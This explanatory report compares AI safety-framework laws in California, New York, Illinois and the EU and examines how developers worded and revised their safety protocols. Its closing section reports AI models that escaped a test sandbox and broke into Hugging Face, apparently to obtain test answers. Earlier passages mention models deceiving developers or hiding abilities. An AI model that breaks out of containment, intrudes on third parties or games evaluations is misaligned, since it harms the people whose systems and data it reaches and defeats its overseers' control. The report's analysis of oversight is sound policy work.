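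The auditor then writes a signed report on whether the developer has "substantially complied". The auditor must explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, describe the audit methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The law also lets officials request the report "with redactions", so they probably cannot insist on the full text.

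Illinois thereby deals with one weakness of SB 53, that outsiders can seldom tell whether a company has followed its framework. If Larkfield promised no more than 10 harmful answers in 1,000 and released a model that gave 30, an auditor with access to the test records should notice. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification.

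But the auditor verifies compliance with rules that the developer wrote. The law does not require the auditor to assess whether a limit of 10 is strict enough or a threshold is sensible. An auditor who read Pennmoor's promise of "appropriate" filtering would have little to test. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required auditors to identify passages too unclear for them to judge, but Illinois's law does not.

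An audit could make vague promises more attractive. In the invented figures used earlier for California, Larkfield expected to pay $120,000 a year in penalties and Pennmoor $4,800, largely because Larkfield's precise promise was easier to break. Suppose audits raise the chance that officials discover and prove a breach from 50% to 90% for Larkfield, and from 20% to 30% for Pennmoor. If the average penalty stays the same, Larkfield's expected penalties rise to $216,000 a year and Pennmoor's to $7,200, so the gap almost doubles. In return, customers could see that Larkfield kept precise promises. Whether that is worth the added risk depends on how much customers care.

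As with private auditors in other industries, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and it can hire a different one the next year.

Illinois's penalties match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can sue for them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier, engrossed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, counts failure to obtain an audit as a violation and, much like SB 53, protects safety staff who report dangers or violations.

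### The European Union's general duty

The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, starts with specific duties rather than a protocol. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. A systemic risk is, roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models, including harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

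The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the provider learns that it will, but can argue that the model is an exception. This threshold is lower than SB 53's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, for example, would fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model but would be presumed to be covered in Europe.

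These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Article 55 is as general as SB 1047's standard of reasonable care, so a provider could easily be unsure what counts as enough. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is meant to clarify this. Its safety and security chapter contains ten commitments, and the first is to write and follow a Safety and Security Framework.

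### What the Code fixes and what it leaves open

The Code prescribes more of the protocol's content than any of the state laws. A signatory must assess four risks for every covered model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks the model might pose. The states' definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation as such.

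For each of the four risks, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. It must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when its models might reach the next one. It must also justify its criteria for accepting a risk and apply them with a safety margin. If it can't conclude that the risks are acceptable, it may not go ahead with the model until it has reduced them.

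Larkfield's biological threshold, a doubling of novices' success, would count as measurable under the Code. A threshold such as "significant assistance" probably wouldn't, unless Larkfield said how it would measure significance.

Both the company's own staff and independent outside evaluators must test the model. A signatory can do without the outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

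The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives far more than the American agencies do. The signatory must send it:

- the framework, unredacted, within five business days of confirming it, and each update on the same schedule
- a Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on the market, that sets out the test results and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable
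- updated reports at least every six months for the company's most capable models
- reports of serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm.

The public may see less, because a signatory has to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Code still leaves the central choices to the developer, which decides where each tier begins, how wide the safety margin is, which tests to run and how much risk to accept. Safeguards must be appropriate and withstand attempts to bypass them, but the Code doesn't specify how many harmful requests a filter may let through. Larkfield could choose 10 or 50 in every 1,000. It would have to justify 50 to an office that can compare it with other companies' figures, whereas SB 53 requires a justification only when a developer changes its framework.

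A signatory can also amend its framework without the AI Office's approval, although the office can object. The signatory must review the framework at least every 12 months and record what it changed and why.

### What signing the Code does

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list.

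A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies with Article 55, and the Commission can take the signatory's commitments into account when setting a fine. However, the Code does not replace the Act or give a legal presumption of compliance, which only a formal European technical standard can provide.

The protocol therefore has a different legal status in Europe than in America. In California, Larkfield violates the law if it breaks its own limit. In Europe, the Commission would treat the same failure as evidence that Larkfield had not adequately mitigated a systemic risk, but would still have to establish a breach of the Act. A company that faithfully follows a lax framework has done what SB 53 requires of it, but the Commission could still find that it has not met Article 55.

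A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same duties under the Act and must show that it meets them by other adequate means. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest it could compare its measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. They also warn that such a company may face more requests for information and for access to its models. A non-signatory can avoid the Code's format, but it will probably have to produce much of the same evidence.

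Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Before then, it had promised to treat signatories still implementing the Code as acting in good faith. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, require the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it. New York gave up a comparable power when it repealed its ban.

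### The four versions compared

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, for Code signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025 |
| Who sets thresholds | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, but tiers for the four main risks must be measurable |
| Who reviews the protocol | No official has to | No official has to, but the state office can make rules | Auditor checks compliance, not whether the rules are good | AI Office receives the full text and can challenge it, but does not approve it |
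| Who audits | Nobody | Nobody | Independent auditor, every year | No yearly compliance audit; outside evaluators test models, with exceptions |
| How the developer may amend it | Without permission; publishes material changes and reasons within 30 days | Same as California | Same as California | Without permission; sends changes and reasons to the AI Office within five business days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

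In all three jurisdictions, the developer sets the thresholds, and no government has to approve them before a model is released. The penalties differ much more. The EU can fine a company with $20 billion in annual turnover up to 3% of that, or $600 million, which is 200 times the $3 million maximum that New York or Illinois can seek for a single repeat violation. A fine of that size could exceed the profit from an early launch, which a $1 million penalty often would not.

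### Whether one document could satisfy all four

A single framework could satisfy the three states without much trouble, because their laws cover the same ten matters, define catastrophic risk the same way and have the same 30-day rule for changes. A developer would have to write the framework in the detail New York requires, and would be wise to write rules that an Illinois auditor can check.

The same document could also serve as the European framework if the developer expanded it to cover manipulation and any other systemic risks, added measurable tiers, safety margins and forecasts, and extended it to models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The developer would have to send changes to the EU within five business days, rather than the 30 days the states allow. Obeying any one of the four sets of rules would not require breaking another.

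Developers using a shared framework would still have to file separate documents. New York and Illinois each require a registration statement, Illinois also requires an audit report, and both states, like California, require regular summaries of risk from internal use. A detailed system card could meet the states' requirement for a transparency report, but the European Model Report must include a fuller argument for why the risk is acceptable.

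The rules on incident reporting differ the most. None of the three states requires developers to report stolen model weights unless somebody is hurt, whereas a signatory of the Code would have five days to report a serious breach of this kind to the AI Office.

A company may also have a legal reason to keep two frameworks. If Larkfield puts its measurable European tiers and its limit of 10 into the framework it publishes in California, it can be penalised there for missing them. It could instead send the AI Office a precise framework and publish a looser one for the states. The state laws forbid materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so the two frameworks could not contradict each other on anything important. But a public framework that was just less specific than the European one would probably be lawful in California and Illinois. New York's "in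 detail" requirement would be the main obstacle.

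## How developers wrote their protocols once the law applied, December 2025 to 2026

By the middle of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had one framework written to satisfy the law and an older one kept as the company's own safety policy, so whether California can enforce a promise may depend on which document contains it.

| Company | Document | Version and date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025, since expanded | SB 53 and other legal requirements |
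| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 2026 | Voluntary safety policy |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | SB 53, and a public summary of its EU framework |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0, September 2025 | General safety framework |
| Meta | Superintelligence Scaling Framework | 2.1, October 2026 | General safety framework, formerly the Frontier AI Framework |
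| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | General safety framework |

It is unclear whether the last three companies also keep separate documents for the law. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) cites one framework each for Google DeepMind and Meta, but it also cites only one each for Anthropic and OpenAI, so its citations are weak evidence that no other documents exist. Google DeepMind and xAI finished the versions in the table before Newsom signed SB 53.

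### What the second document keeps outside the law

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage or loss of control by AI. Anthropic uses it to sort models into capability tiers and to describe its safeguards, protection of model weights and response to incidents. By July 2026, Anthropic (2026) also listed harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that signatories of the EU's Code must assess.

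Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that its Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy", even where it went beyond the law or differed from it. In the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company uses "catastrophic risk" only for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and leaves SB 53's definition to its compliance documents. It wants the policy to focus on the dangers it considers most important rather than cover every legal obligation. That is a sensible reason to have two documents, since a company may want to try out an ambitious rule without first asking its lawyers about the penalties for a breach.

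But several of Anthropic's most important promises are in the voluntary policy. They include publishing a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, having outsiders review some of these reports, and delaying development in certain circumstances. The policy also contains Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and Anthropic has named the other document as that framework. So California probably can't fine Anthropic just for breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy.

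The Attorney General might argue that the voluntary policy also meets SB 53's definition of a frontier AI framework, since a policy meant to prevent human extinction presumably helps to prevent 50 deaths. To agree, a court would have to explain why Anthropic's own choice of which document is its framework should not be decisive. The Attorney General could rely more safely on the ban on misleading statements. Under that ban, Anthropic could not lawfully tell the public that it was following the voluntary policy while ignoring an important part of it, but it could openly drop that part.

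In December 2025, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as competition intensifies. Within ten weeks, in February 2026, it removed the most demanding promise from its voluntary policy and gave competition as the reason. Anthropic made the change openly and explained it at length. SB 53 would have allowed a similar change to the compliance framework as long as the company published a justification.

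On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its own legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its frontier AI framework in California and as the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework in Europe. One sentence of the older Preparedness Framework had already caused a compliance dispute that year, but OpenAI (2026) described that framework as still the foundation of its approach. OpenAI says the older framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the law's computing thresholds. It therefore suits dangerous models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. OpenAI was applying the Preparedness Framework in August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model.

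### How firmly the documents are worded

None of the main biological thresholds includes a number. OpenAI's second tier begins when a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to someone with a basic technical background who is trying to make a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's begins when a model can "significantly help" a person with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Larkfield's hypothetical result, in which novices succeeded 1.7 times as often with the model, could be judged above or below either threshold.

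OpenAI does, however, use a fixed baseline, comparing a model with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's baseline is the best AI models of 2023. A developer with a fixed baseline can't make its model look harmless by comparing it with an equally dangerous rival.

Meta has described some of its thresholds as concrete events, so an outsider can picture what would count. One was a fully automated break-in at a large company whose software was up to date and whose staff used multi-factor authentication. But Meta promises to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Singhal points out that Meta decides which levels are acceptable.

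xAI had the most precise limits. Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies, reports that xAI would keep its models from answering more than about 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. For loss of control, it required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Anyone with the results could check these limits, but they are not strict. One answer in 20 is the same as 50 in 1,000, the looser of the two limits imagined for Larkfield, and a model that lied 49% of the time on MASK would pass.

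The required safeguards are vaguer in OpenAI's legal document than in Anthropic's voluntary one. OpenAI "implements appropriate safety mitigations" and tailors them "as appropriate", which is almost exactly what Larkfield's vague competitor, Pennmoor, promised. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it leaves "acceptable" undefined and relies on "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. It is much more specific about protecting unreleased weights from theft. The protections it lists include encryption, multi-factor authentication, approval by several people and detailed logs.

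Anthropic requires its filters on chemical and biological questions to be "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", an earlier filtering system whose performance outsiders can use as a reference. The details may change, but Anthropic says it "will maintain equally or more robust measures". Other promises are easier to keep. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic will either keep its practice in line with the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", so it can drop the safeguard and report the change later without breaking its promise.

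In its document, OpenAI uses "will" mostly for reports, reviews and updates, and never to promise a particular safeguard for a model. It describes its safeguards in the present tense, and says it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". SB 53 only requires a developer to describe its approach to outside assessment, so this wording is probably lawful in California. The EU's Code generally requires independent evaluators, so OpenAI must either have a firmer rule in its full European framework or rely on one of the Code's exceptions.

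The Code requires measurable tiers for manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and publishes no tiers. It argues that monitoring after release works better against influence campaigns than testing beforehand. The unpublished version of its protocol may contain more detail.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only narrowly. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to models used internally, where the danger is that a model will circumvent oversight. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, which includes that danger but is not limited to it. The risk that an employee could use an unfiltered internal model to design a pathogen would seem to fall within the statute but outside OpenAI's stated scope.

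Anthropic goes further than the law on internal use, though only in its voluntary policy. If it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than any it has publicly analysed, it will publish an analysis within 30 days of making that determination. SB 53 requires developers only to send confidential summaries to the state.

The voluntary policy is also harder to amend. As in 2023, Anthropic's board must approve every change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework and presents material ones to two board-level bodies "for oversight". OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update, the longest delay SB 53 allows. Stelling and colleagues quote the phrase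 "may be updated if deemed necessary" from Google DeepMind's framework as an example of its discretionary wording.

Both companies' voluntary documents account for careless competitors. According to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, the 2025 Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI left this clause out of the Frontier Governance Framework. It may not need one there, since it can change what risk it considers acceptable.

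Anthropic promises to delay a very capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, or if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained catastrophic risk and it has not yet done as well. Neither promise applies if Anthropic has close competitors and some of them have not contained that risk. That is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which a promise to delay would hurt Anthropic most. The company says it would still "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

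### What changed in 2025 and 2026, and why

Anthropic had begun to loosen its policy well before SB 53. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold buffer between its tests and the real danger threshold, and went from full assessments every three months to every six. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, and required staff to argue instead that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said that frequent testing had interfered with better testing, and that fixed tests could miss new dangers. Both reasons are plausible, but an outsider can check a fixed test more easily than an argument.

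In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise, made in its first policy, to define each safety level before it trained models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, written when Claude Opus 4 came out that May, objected that one of the company's earliest promises had disappeared with little notice. Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up PDF but had not highlighted it on the web page listing past versions. Its current changelog mentions it. Also in May, the company excluded more kinds of insider from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that criminals were more likely to get around its filters than to steal one.

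When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it promised "stronger requirements" for showing that it had reduced a risk enough (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, found the new structure clearer and welcomed its attention to misaligned models in internal use. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not stated how confident it needed to be that its safeguards worked.

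The rewrite also removed persuasion from the tracked risks, on the ground that it did not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. OpenAI's first framework had rated extreme powers of persuasion as critical, and it is hard to see why a model with such powers would now be less dangerous. Harmful manipulation has since returned in the Frontier Governance Framework, presumably because the EU's Code names it. In this case the law led OpenAI to restore a risk it had dropped from its voluntary protocol, though the company has so far said little about how it would measure that risk.

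xAI moved from a draft to a final framework in August 2025 and removed specific capability thresholds on the way. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. Perhaps xAI had decided that the thresholds were badly designed. But a company that deletes a limit just after passing it should explain why, which xAI did not clearly do. Google DeepMind extended its framework the following month to cover models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down.

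Anthropic made the largest revision, on 24 February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do and a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It said the rewrite was meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

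Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument is serious, and a promise to pause even if others did not was always going to be hard to keep. But any developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, all their standards may fall. Anthropic had also agreed at Seoul in 2024 not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not bring below its thresholds. That promise, which had no exception for competition, is hard to reconcile with the new policy.

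The rewrite made some procedures stricter. It introduced the Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on what other developers are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The company also plans to have an outside party check about once a year whether it has followed the policy's main procedures.

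Anthropic had made four more, smaller revisions by July. In April it gave the trust power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. In July it began to require a public notice of every redaction, but it also stopped requiring that all staff with ordinary clearance receive the full Risk Reports, and instead required that at least 200 employees receive them. It revised the threshold for new biological weapons once and the threshold for automated research twice, admitting that the automated research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic still listed the July version as current in early December.

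### Anthropic meets its threshold for automated research

A model that can do AI research might help build a better model, which could do still better research, until capabilities improve faster than anyone can assess them. Anthropic considers its threshold for this danger reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress has dramatically accelerated for reasons that probably involve automated research.

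"Dramatically" means at least twice the normal rate. In Anthropic's example, developers would normally use three times as much computing power after a year, and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The new rate must also be double the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. In July Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it was much faster than it would have been without AI.

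Anthropic can apply the test to what it has observed or to what it expects. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned public share offering, it announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the filing changed. In an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic had warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the next one, it removed a sentence stating that no current model exceeded the threshold. The day before, it had written in the technical report for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. This is compatible with the announcement, which concerns the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

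Acting on a forecast makes sense here because by the time benchmark results show that progress has doubled, the research behind them is already over. But forecasts are hard for outsiders to check, and Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had put the acceleration below a factor of two, according to Zinner, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by July.

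Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. Its plan for this point includes unconventional security research and what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical development work and uses AI to look for threats from employees and AI systems. Anthropic also promises to test systematically whether its models are safe and honest, and to have an internal red team that finds more ways past its filters than the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had already reached the red-team goal, on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with recent bounty programmes for its biological-weapons filters.

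Anthropic must also obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses this threshold. Because Anthropic relied on expectations, the company may have met the threshold even though none of its existing models has. It could then argue that no current model is highly capable and that the requirement does not yet apply. The promises to delay development use the same definition, although one also covers models that Anthropic will imminently develop. Zinner reports that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" and intended to publish more.

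Under the 2025 policy, the consequences could have been more severe, because that policy required adequate safeguards before Anthropic trained or deployed a model with catastrophic capabilities. Critics thought the new response was far too weak. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. SB 53 probably added nothing, since the threshold and the plan are both part of the voluntary policy.

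### Grading the texts

Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to measure what developers commit to in their protocols. They grouped their 65 criteria into four equally weighted areas. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention it, 50% if the framework covered it moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if nothing could be improved. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher graded three areas and another graded the fourth, governance. Two more then checked the results for consistency.

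| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
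| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

The gap between the best and the typical practice was widest in governance. A company that copied the best provision for each criterion would score 75% there, while the median score was 20%. Other industries have long had risk officers and internal auditors, so AI companies have little need to invent anything here. Yet only Anthropic described a role like chief risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. The companies did even worse on having a process to discover risks they were not already tracking, where none scored above 10%.

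These grades have several limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They measured whether a framework described a practice, not whether the practice was good. A threshold set far too high could earn as many points as a sensible one, so a lax filter limit like xAI's would not necessarily lower a company's grade. A company might also do less than it commits to in writing. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a technical report on the model, despite having committed to share its test results. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, also helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third.

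Other graders rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead because its framework contained more explicit promises. The Future of Life Institute's index, which covers safety practices more broadly, ranks Google DeepMind above Meta.

Timing is the bigger problem in judging how legal enforcement changed these texts. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy and chose not to score the Frontier Compliance Framework, which they considered less comprehensive. The study's highest grade therefore went to a voluntary document that Anthropic has since replaced. OpenAI published its legal document too late for the study, and the Future of Life Institute issued its grades in November 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

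### Whether enforcement made the promises vaguer

Anthropic's policy has become less precise about safeguards and more precise about procedure. The 2023 version gave numbers for its safety buffer, its testing schedule and the expert testing it required before a release. In the current version, most of the numbers concern reports, deadlines and who must receive what. An exception is the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic now defines by a doubling of progress. OpenAI's legal document similarly sets firm dates for reviewing and publishing the framework but describes most of its safeguards against public misuse as "appropriate".

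This is what one would expect if companies feared penalties for breaking precise promises, but it is weak evidence that SB 53 was the cause. Anthropic started loosening its policy in 2024, before any law required it to follow one. The policy it loosened most in 2026 was the voluntary one, where a fine was least likely, and competition is enough to explain that change. SB 53 also mainly requires developers to describe processes, so a document written to comply with it would naturally do the same.

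The decision to write separate documents is better evidence, because both companies already had a protocol that they could have adapted into their legal framework. Differences between the law's definitions and those in their own policies may partly explain the decision. Scoring the Frontier Compliance Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework against the same 65 criteria as the voluntary policies would help. Lower scores for the legal documents on thresholds and safeguards would suggest that the companies promise less where a state can hold them to it.

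## Disputes over compliance in 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex and the Hugging Face attack

Critics accused OpenAI twice in 2026 of breaking its Preparedness Framework. In February, a watchdog group complained that the company had released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards the framework required. In July, OpenAI's models attacked another company during a test, and several experts argued that under the framework, OpenAI should already have stopped developing them. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, but the front page of its complaint cites two much older laws and not SB 53.

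### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman called the model the first to reach the framework's High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, which had earlier checked whether companies kept their Seoul promises, argued that a High rating required safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

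OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with the model. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the explanation was meant to clarify that wording.

In July, Nolan (2026) wrote in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that, at the High level, the framework requires OpenAI to tighten security, guard against misuse once it releases the model, guard against misalignment when it uses the model heavily inside the company, and help other organisations defend themselves.

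| | When OpenAI needs safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|
| The framework, as Nolan summarises it | The model has High cyber ability and OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale |
| The Midas Project's reading | The model has High cyber ability |
| OpenAI's reading | The model has High cyber ability and long-range autonomy |

As summarised, the text supports the Midas Project better. The condition it sets is the scale of internal use, not autonomy. The Midas Project's reading does not fit perfectly, because the group complained that the safeguards were missing before OpenAI released the model, while the framework ties them to internal use. OpenAI could have argued that it hardly used the model itself, but that would have been difficult for a software company with a new coding model, and it chose a different defence.

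OpenAI's reading makes practical sense, because a model that can hack but loses track of its work after an hour is unlikely to carry out a long campaign against its developer. That is a reason to add an autonomy condition to the framework, but it doesn't show that the framework already had one.

Even under its own reading, OpenAI had to establish that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability, and relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI treated an uncertain result as though its model had not crossed the threshold, which is the opposite of how Larkfield, the imaginary developer with the biology filter, treated its own uncertain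 test result.

OpenAI could have avoided most of the argument by amending the framework before the release, which SB 53 allows if a developer publishes the change and its reasons. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, made this point at the time and said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI instead left the framework unchanged and put its interpretation in the safety report. If the interpretation was a material change, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days. If it only clarified the existing framework, the law required nothing more. A developer that can call a change a clarification can therefore avoid having to justify it.

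SB 53 doesn't specify how to interpret a framework, so a court would have had to decide which side the unclear wording in OpenAI's framework should favour. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project's reading. But they also tend to interpret laws that impose penalties narrowly, which would favour OpenAI's. If courts took the narrow approach, a developer would be safer with an unclear rule than with a clear one.

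No court has considered the question. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No case over GPT-5.3-Codex has since become public.

Nolan reported in February that the commitments in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework were legally binding, but in July called the same document voluntary. Both descriptions may be right. In February the Preparedness Framework seems to have been the only document that could serve as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, but in May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework for that purpose. If a similar dispute arose now, OpenAI could argue that the sentence at issue is no longer in the document that California enforces.

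### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure their full ability. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a test environment isolated from the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

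The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved roughly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction), according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents gained access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable unreleased model.

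The attack also revived the February dispute. OpenAI had argued then that it didn't need safeguards against misalignment because GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. But OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity, and the models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. Under OpenAI's reading, the framework seems to have required them, unless the company could show that a test does not count as large-scale internal deployment.

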